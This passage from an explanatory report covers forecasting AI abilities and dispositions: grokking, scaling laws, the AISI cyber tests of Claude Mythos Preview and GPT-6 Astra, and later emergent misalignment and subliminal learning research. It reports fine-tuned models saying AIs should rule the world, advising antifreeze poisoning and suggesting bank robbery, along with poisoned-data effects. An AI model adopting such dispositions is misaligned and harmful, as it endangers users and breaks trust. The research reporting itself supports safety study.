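| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circles form, and the training answers increasingly depend on them | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Drops suddenly |

Weight decay drives the change, because the circles solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. With less weight decay, the delay between fitting the training pairs and getting new ones right was much longer, and without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, these networks didn't grok at all. There was no delay when the networks had enough training data.

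According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues used the idea of two competing solutions in 2023 to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general solution goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples. They then confirmed the prediction by experiment.

The optimiser affects both when grokking happens and whether it lasts. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) compared AdamW with Muon on the same 113-hour clock, using five seeds and settings selected for each optimiser. The median run grokked at update 8,300 with AdamW and 5,400 with Muon. The times varied by 7,700 updates with AdamW but only 100 with Muon.

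However, the ability later broke down in all nine Muon configurations tested, and in four of the seven AdamW configurations that had grokked. In five Muon runs examined closely, the hidden layers still encoded the answers, but an AdamW update to the output layer had left the network unable to use them properly. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) adds that the comparison depends heavily on the learning rate. At 0.01, networks learned a 97-hour clock in about 400 updates, but with AdamW their accuracy then dipped below 90% 58 to 82 times.

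Hidden layers can also encode an answer before the network uses it. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on arithmetic on a 31-hour clock, with an optimiser related to Muon. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8% in each run, while accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to over 90%. At regular intervals, they fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activity, using only the training pairs. This separate layer reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did.

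### How many jumps make a smooth curve

A language model's loss falls smoothly, even if its abilities appear in jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. In their model, a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, and the network learns the most frequently used ones first.

Suppose that every token requires exactly one skill, and that the loss is 1 on tokens whose skill the network lacks and 0 on the others. Suppose also that a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of all tokens require the k-th most common skill, so half require the first, a sixth the second and a twelfth the third. If the network learns the skills in this order, its average loss after learning K of them is 1/(K + 1).

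| Skills learned | Loss | Fall in loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

When the network learns the hundredth skill, its score on a test of that skill goes from 0% to 100%, but its overall loss falls by only 1%. Induction heads are an exception because so many tokens depend on them that the overall loss drops noticeably when they form. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning an ability such as arithmetic would change the loss far too little to see on the curve.

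How quickly the loss falls depends on when the network learns each skill. In an example from *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, if the network learns one skill after another at a steady pace. If rarer skills take proportionally longer to learn, the loss falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) tested the idea on a network learning 64 parity tasks, some much more common in the data than others. The loss on each task fell sharply, but the drop in the average loss was about 23 times as spread out as the drop on a typical task. The network usually learned more common tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and when it was learned.

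In their theory, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. The difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. For example, x⁸ is easier to compute for a network that can already square numbers. In tasks built from two parts, the loss fell to a plateau when the network learned one part and fell again when it learned the other. But when the combined task was five times as common as its simpler component, the network mostly learned the combined task first.

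The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues extracted candidate skills from a model's gradients and found tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly fitted the theory. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerge in a similar order across model families, so a developer might at least be able to forecast that order from earlier models.

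### What an observer could predict, and when

Each of these mechanisms makes some things predictable before training and others only while it is under way. Some details become clear only afterwards.

| Mechanism | Before training | During training | Only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity | That there will be a plateau, and roughly how its length grows with the number of bits | That the weights are moving steadily, even if the error is flat | The exact time of the jump for a given set of starting weights |
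| Attention patterns | That longer inputs will delay learning and more heads will speed it up | Whether heads are starting to attend to the right tokens, if the observer knows which tokens those are | Which heads will do the work |
| Induction heads | Roughly when they will form, from the batch size and passage length | A more precise time, from the head that attends to the previous token | How many other abilities depend on them |
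| Grokking | That weight decay will favour a general solution with small weights, if the network can find one | Whether the hidden layers already support correct answers to new examples | Which circles the network uses |
| Sum of jumps | The loss, and that common skills tend to come before rare ones of similar difficulty | Progress on each skill for which the observer has a test | The full list of skills |

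The entries under "during training" mostly assume that the observer already knows which ability to look for. Nanda and colleagues needed to study the finished network to find the five circles, and they acknowledge that their measures can't predict when grokking will happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the usual procedure as working out the mechanism in the finished network and then applying the measure to earlier checkpoints. Fitting a new output layer still requires a test of the ability, though not knowledge of the mechanism.

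When researchers know the mechanism behind an ability, they can forecast when it will appear. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings apart from the seed, and used the appearance of the previous-token head to forecast when each would learn to copy. The median forecast came 975 updates ahead, or about 15% of the run. Forecast intervals 300 updates wide included the actual time in all 15 runs that Howe held out for testing. Training loss predicted the order of the runs equally well, but only about 50 updates ahead.

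Howe then designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without copying. In ten runs that couldn't learn to copy, the previous-token head still appeared, so the warning was false every time. The false alarms all disappeared when the warning also required an early improvement in copying. So even a reliable precursor can mislead if the data also makes it useful for something else.

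Some possible warning signs don't depend on a particular mechanism. One is a drop in the total size of the weights, which often happens as a network moves from memorising to a general solution. But *ILDR* (2026) notes that this drop usually comes during the jump in performance or after it, too late for a warning.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) had more success with a measure of how much the result of two updates depends on their order. In a task that involves translating simple commands into actions, the measure rose before the jump in all 11 runs where the researchers could detect a rise. It rose after 3% to 47% of the time to the jump had passed. A developer who saw such a signal in a language model would have reason to expect a change, but couldn't tell from the signal alone which ability was about to appear.

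## How well abilities have been forecast

A developer deciding whether to pay for a training run can't wait for warning signs inside the network, so the forecast has to come from smaller or earlier models. Developers routinely forecast the loss this way. Forecasts of abilities have been accurate much less consistently, and most published tests of them use large models that had already been trained.

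### The formula for the loss

The usual scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made standard in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five numbers to the losses of smaller models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because the same words can continue in different ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. For a fixed amount of data, E + B/D^β is the L∞ in Du and colleagues' formula.

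Realistic round values are E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 400, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They give:

| Parameters | Training tokens | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.70 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 2.57 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.70 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.70 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.86 |

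With only 20 billion tokens, no model could get below 2.22, however large it was. This is why developers increase parameters and data together.

The constants are fitted to one training recipe, so a developer who changes the dataset, the tokenizer or the optimiser may have to fit them again. The formula also covers only pretraining, whereas the models people use have gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

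Even a perfect forecast of L isn't enough to predict a model's abilities, because a skill that few tokens require barely changes the average loss. A forecast that is right to two decimal places can fit both a model that has learned a rare kind of arithmetic and one that hasn't. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models can have the same average loss but quite different distributions of loss across individual tokens.

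### From compute to loss to score

The most common way to forecast an ability has two steps. The forecaster first uses a scaling law to predict the loss of the planned model, then converts that loss into a test score with a curve fitted to existing models. The curve is usually logistic:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest score the model can reach, and L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two. The steepness k is negative because scores rise as the loss falls.

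The second step fails when every existing model still scores at chance. For example, on a test with four options per question, b is 0.25. If a is 0.75 and k is −20, a curve with L₀ at 2.0 and a curve with L₀ at 1.8 both give 25.0% for the first two models in the table, which have losses of 2.57 and 2.38. For the largest model, with a loss of 1.86, the first curve gives 96% and the second gives 42%. The developer would need more than a million test questions to tell the curves apart using the smaller models.

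In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often scores follow a regular curve. They used models that Gadre and colleagues had trained in 2024 and tested on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly enough to fall close to a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The 39% is the share of tasks where a curve fitted the results of models already trained, so it isn't a success rate for forecasts.

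The text researchers use to measure the loss can also change the result. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on a web dataset called C4 and others on one called RedPajama. Both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed much better when it was measured on computer code. On a test of answering questions in a conversation, measuring the loss on code instead of C4 reversed which dataset looked better.

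A regular curve in one laboratory does not guarantee one in another. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a second team on ten shared tasks. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one set of models and followed a clean curve in the other. One difference was that Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices. On another test, the second team's models showed no trend only because their losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues think better methods might overcome some of these problems.

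Krajewski and colleagues fit accuracy directly to compute instead of forecasting loss first, so errors in a loss forecast can't carry over into the accuracy forecast. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), one version of this approach uses only models that already score above chance, so it can forecast further improvement only after accuracy has started to rise. This work, too, fits curves to models that have already been trained.

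In one of the few real forecasts, OpenAI recorded predictions of GPT-4's scores on groups of short programming problems before the model had finished training. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes most of these predictions as accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would be most likely to show.

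### Making small models reveal a coming ability

If small models score zero on a task, a forecaster can make it easier until they succeed at least some of the time. Snell and colleagues tried this in 2024 by fine-tuning the models, which means training them a little further on examples of the task. They varied the number of examples and fitted a curve to the results to estimate how a larger model would do without fine-tuning. Other researchers gave small models many attempts at each problem, which takes a lot of computation when success is rare.

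Van Adrichem and colleagues give the model hints instead. One version provides the first part of a worked solution, another provides the whole solution with some words hidden, and in a third, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. The hint level H is 0 for the original test and rises with the amount of help.

They found that accuracy depends on compute and hints together in a simple way. Apart from a floor for very weak models, their formula is

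accuracy = l + (h − l) / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of the training compute to base 10, and l and h are the lowest and highest accuracies the curve can reach. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 8, raising H by a quarter would help as much as ten times the compute. Small models with hints therefore show how steep the curve is, and setting H to 0 gives the forecast for a large model without hints.

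Their best test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Delphi, a series of open models at twelve levels of compute, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Without hints, every model below 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%. Using only models up to 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, the researchers predicted that model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

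Across all the model families and tests in the main comparison, the median forecast error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In one case, the ordinary curve, fitted to two small models, predicted that a larger model would score nearly 100% on competition mathematics. The larger model scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

These were not forecasts of future models either, because the largest models already existed. For their main results, van Adrichem and colleagues also left out any combination in which even the largest model scored zero. Someone forecasting a future model doesn't know whether the ability is about to appear, so they also need to know how often the method predicts a rise that never happens.

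Chance also affects these forecasts. In the version with a stronger model, the average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with up to three seeds at each level of compute below the largest. It rose to 10.2 points with one seed at each level, which is all many developers can afford.

### Richer signals than the average loss

A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the steps of a correct solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models expert solutions to hard problems and recorded their predictions for each token. From these they calculated 80 measures, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's five most likely, with extra weight on rare tokens or on places where the model's predictions were uncertain.

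One study tested 18 reasoning models with 600 million to 70 billion parameters on six problem sets covering mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. A combination of its 80 measures, chosen using four of the sets, ranked the models on the other two with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means exactly the right order. Loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of only 0.36. Loss is therefore a poor guide to which of several differently trained models reasons best, even though it works well within a single series.

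This experiment compares finished models and doesn't predict how an untrained one will perform. Patel and colleagues also extrapolated within training runs, using early checkpoints to predict accuracy at up to 18 times the compute with about half the error of existing methods. That is closer to a forecast, but they again knew how the runs had ended.

Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast task scores, rather than choosing a formula. It learned from 144 training runs of language models, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, it takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores.

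The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true future loss. Its uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, since the range that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%. A version without the token probabilities was only slightly worse on many tasks, so much of the network's success came from the early scores alone.

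The test used finished runs but gave the network only their beginnings, so it is a fair imitation of forecasting. The method still requires training the model for the first fifth of the run. An average error of 2 points is also weak evidence that the method can predict rare surprises. If 65 tasks improve gradually and one leaps by 60 points, a predictor that misses only the leap has an average error of less than 1 point.

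### What a given amount of compute can achieve

Post-training makes it harder to predict a single model's score from its pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore estimated, for each task, the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026). They used results from about 5,000 models on public leaderboards and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

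They then fitted the boundaries to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. If a boundary holds, 98% of the newer models should fall below it. On four of the six tasks, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary.

This test follows chronological order more closely than most, though the researchers already had the later models when they ran it. It also stays within the range of compute that the earlier models covered. The results therefore support forecasts of what models released soon afterwards can do with the same compute, rather than of what a much larger model will do. Accounting for compute improved the forecasts less than one might expect. A boundary that ignored compute missed the intended 98% by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the full curve.

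The forecast probably failed in mathematics because the loss formula leaves out post-training, which developers keep improving. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the boundary on a test of professional knowledge, but they were far below it on mathematics and following instructions, where progress depends heavily on post-training.

### The cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview

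In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too capable at hacking for general release. News reports often say that nobody trained the model to hack. In Anthropic's own technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) likewise write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

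The cyber section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a much longer report on the model, doesn't repeat the statement. The card describes the training data only as a mixture of web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, so outsiders can't tell how much of it concerned computer security. Anthropic apparently had no special programme for hacking, but the training data may still have included a great deal of relevant material.

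The ability to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in other software to do something that software's makers meant to prevent, rose steeply between Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, and Mythos Preview. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

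The count makes the change look broader than it was. According to Anthropic, almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, so much of the gain was in exploiting those two reliably. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when the testers removed those two flaws. It could exploit four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

Another test recorded partial progress as well as full success. Carlini and colleagues graded the crashes that models caused in about a thousand open-source projects, from tier 1 for a simple crash to tier 5 for full control of the program. From about 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 reached the first two tiers a few hundred times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten targets. Recording only tier 5 would have shown no success before Mythos Preview and missed Opus 4.6's progress on the lower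 tiers.

Independent researchers soon built harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one of these, with 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. The paper also updates an older trend in how much simulated money models could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold digital currency. Anthropic had expected the growth to level off eventually, but the doubling time had shortened from 1.1 months to 0.7 months. This doesn't refute the prediction, because it gave no date, but without a date the prediction would have been no use to anyone planning for 2026.

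Carlini and colleagues also remark that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. A developer who took this link seriously could have expected a model that was better at programming to be better at hacking too. None of the documents contains a forecast, made before training, of how much better at hacking the model would be.

### Tests that fell sooner than expected

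The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. An attack on one network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. This is a milder version of the scoring effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described, because the average number of steps completed rose moderately while the whole attack succeeded for the first time.

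AISI also found that models got further when it let them generate more text, up to the 100-million-token limit. A forecast of an ability therefore has to specify how much computation the model may use during the test, which the scaling law for the loss doesn't include.

Later models passed the harder tests within months:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 completed 16 of 32 steps on average | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version finished 6 of 10 in May |
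| Cooling Tower, an industrial network | No model had finished it by April 2026 | The newer version of Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts in May |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt | GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, in results published in December |

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported test results from May, only a month after the first ones. The model's cyber capabilities had advanced between two versions, so a forecast tied to the model's name would already have been out of date.

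Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. Its designers put the network through a security review and planted no route for an attacker to find (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

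AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show how the models would perform against a company with an alert security team, but the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still informative.

AISI's staff wrongly expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the curve fits, this forecast was about models that hadn't yet taken the test, and the people who made it knew the test unusually well.

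### Whether the overall trends gave warning

Trends that combine many tests have done better than predictions about single ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It places models and tests on one scale by assuming that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ability − difficulty)))

and choosing the abilities and difficulties that best fit the known scores. A model does well on a test whose difficulty is below its ability and badly on one whose difficulty is above it.

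Anthropic fitted its own version of the index to about 300 models and hundreds of tests. The scores of its best models had risen steadily until Mythos Preview, which scored above the trend. Anthropic estimated that improvement was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the trend bent upward as before, depending on where it placed the bend. The uncertainty is large because few tests were hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

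The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the break should have surprised nobody, since Mythos is larger than Anthropic's earlier models. A trend line based on release dates will underestimate any model that is unusually large for its time. Anthropic attributes the break to unpublished advances by its human researchers. Both explanations could be true, and either way the people inside the company had information that the trend line didn't include. Early signs during training had already suggested to them that the model would be very capable in general.

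Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests of cyber ability. Mythos Preview reached its level about seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 would have predicted, with a 90% interval from three to thirteen months. But nobody could have drawn quite the same trend line in advance, because much of the jump came from two tests that appeared only after Anthropic had announced the model.

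The jump was also uneven across the skills that a single "cyber" score combines. Epoch AI found a clear advance in writing exploits but was much less sure of one in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that and companies had suddenly begun to spend far more on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

The overall trends correctly indicated that models would soon be much better at difficult technical work, including hacking, although Mythos Preview arrived several months sooner than the cyber trend implied. The trends were much less useful for predicting which test models would solve next. To turn a forecast of the index into a forecast for one test, we need to know the test's difficulty, which we can estimate only from models that solve some of it. While every model fails a test such as Zero Energy, we can place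 its difficulty above every model's score on the index, but we can't tell how far above.

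## Behaviour that the training data does not show

A model's dispositions (what it tends to do when many responses are possible) can be as hard to predict as its abilities. Researchers have found datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways that few people reading the data would expect. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, because it takes little enough compute to repeat with many datasets.

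### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found the best-known case by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment, meaning how well it fits human values and goals, it gave itself only 40 out of 100. When they went on to ask ordinary questions, the model wrote that AIs should rule the world and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

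Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that results from training on a narrow task. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers to 20% of eight selected questions and 5.9% of a larger set, while the original model almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. The 20% figure is somewhat misleading. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour.

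The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes how the team varied the data to find the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 insecure answers with no warning | Broad misalignment |
| Secure answers to the same requests | No misalignment |
| The same insecure answers, but the user asks for insecure code for teaching | No misalignment |
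| Only 500 different insecure answers | Little misalignment |

In the third case, the model learned to produce the same code, but in response to requests that made the code harmless. So the effect depends on both the flawed code and its context.

Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. They were judging results already described to them rather than making their own forecasts, but their ratings suggest that few of them would have predicted the misalignment.

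The first result made similar ones easier to expect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice on any of these subjects produced broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

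Fine-tuning on the same data doesn't misalign every model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both of the seeds tested, and three more did with only one. The misalignment also tended to appear late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by update 8 of 40, before its other answers got worse, so stopping early would have avoided most of the harm.

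The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that misalignment rates change with the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways.

### Subliminal learning

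In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data in which a reader can find no sign of it. In emergent misalignment, a careful reader can at least see that something is wrong with the code. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

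A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose it has one adjustable weight w, which starts at 1, and outputs a score of 2w for a certain number and 3w for the word "cat". We make a teacher by raising w to 1.1, which raises its score for "cat" from 3 to 3.3 and its score for the number from 2 to 2.2. A student that starts from the original network and learns only to match the teacher's score for the number must also raise w to 1.1, so its score for "cat" becomes 3.3 too.

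Now suppose another student outputs 2w for the number but −3w for "cat". The same training lowers its score for "cat" from −3 to −3.3. So the effect of the data depends on how the network already connects the two outputs.

The argument for a network with many weights is similar. Let Δ be the small change in the weights that turned the original network into the teacher. Let J be a matrix with the rate at which each output on the number task changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on that task then differ from the original's by about JΔ. If the student starts at the original weights and trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first gradient descent update is

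δ = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this update and the teacher's change is

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is positive if the teacher's change affects the number task at all. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by ‖δ‖² − 2Δ · δ, as *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also sets out. A small enough update therefore brings the student closer to the teacher, even though the numbers have nothing to do with cats.

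If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and its update is no longer guaranteed to overlap with Δ. The same weight may also have a different function in each network.

The argument doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will spread, because the rest of the update could push that trait the other way. It also doesn't carry over directly to Adam. If Δ is (1, −2) and gradient descent's update is proportional to (10, 1), their overlap is 8. Adam's first update would be proportional to (1, 1), which has an overlap of −1. In practice, subliminal learning happens with several optimisers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites one team that thought an adaptive optimiser such as Adam was necessary, and another that produced the effect with both SGD and Muon.

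### Must teacher and student start alike?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with unrelated starting weights, as we would expect from the argument. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more thoroughly with 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia. They counted how many students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

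| Shared by teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The rise is the percentage-point increase in the probability of naming the animal. Fewer than 5% of students would normally beat every control by chance, so some preference passes even between models with different starting weights, though usually very little. In OLMo models, sharing a pretraining dataset helped slightly more than sharing starting weights. The gradient argument therefore explains the strongest cases but not every case.

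Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies and no other pattern. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Counting the numbers would show that some were unusually common, but not that they would make one particular network prefer bears.

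A forecaster would clearly need to know the training settings as well as the data. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to each table of weights and leaves the table unchanged. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the question came with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they call it an artefact of LoRA. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect while training all the weights of Pythia, so LoRA isn't essential to it.

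### The effect of a single example

The overlap of two gradients can also help predict how training on one example will change the loss on a test question. Suppose that, at the current weights, the gradient of the loss is (3, 1) for the question and (2, −1) for the example. Their overlap is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1), or 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient descent update on the example lowers the loss on the question by about 0.05. If the example's gradient were (−1, 2) instead, the overlap would be −1, and the loss on the question would rise by about 0.01.

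Data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its training data were different. One could remove an example and retrain the model, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes far too much computation. Influence functions instead estimate how the final weights would shift if one example counted slightly more in training, and then how that shift would change a prediction.

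According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the exact influence function predicts almost perfectly how a change in the data will alter the loss on a given test example. But calculating it means tracing each example's effect through the whole training process, which takes a lot of computation and requires a training run to trace. Researchers therefore use approximations for large models, and these are much less reliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influences on language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

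Examples can also interact, so adding up their separate effects may give a wrong prediction. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that some harmful examples had little effect alone but caused hidden misbehaviour when mixed with clean ones.

### Reading a dataset through the model

A forecaster can also run a whole dataset through the model before fine-tuning and examine the model's activity. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, do this for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises the method, which starts from a description of a trait, such as "evil". The researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the model's activity over each group, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages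 are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the persona vector is (2, 0).

They assess a training set by checking whether its answers lie further along this direction than the model's own answers to the same questions. If so, fine-tuning will probably strengthen the trait. The forecast requires no training, but it covers only traits that someone has thought to describe.

Researchers disagree about whether one direction can represent misalignment in general. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was active in every misaligned version they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions from fine-tuned open models. In one of these models, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity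 of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about zero. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its misalignment worse. A direction extracted after training on one kind of data may therefore not represent the misalignment caused by another.

Li and colleagues predict misalignment question by question instead. Before fine-tuning, they measure how far the model's activity on a test question lies from its average activity on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training prompts later received more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they averaged groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that gave the best result. The measure shows which questions a dataset will affect most, but not whether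 the dataset will cause misalignment.

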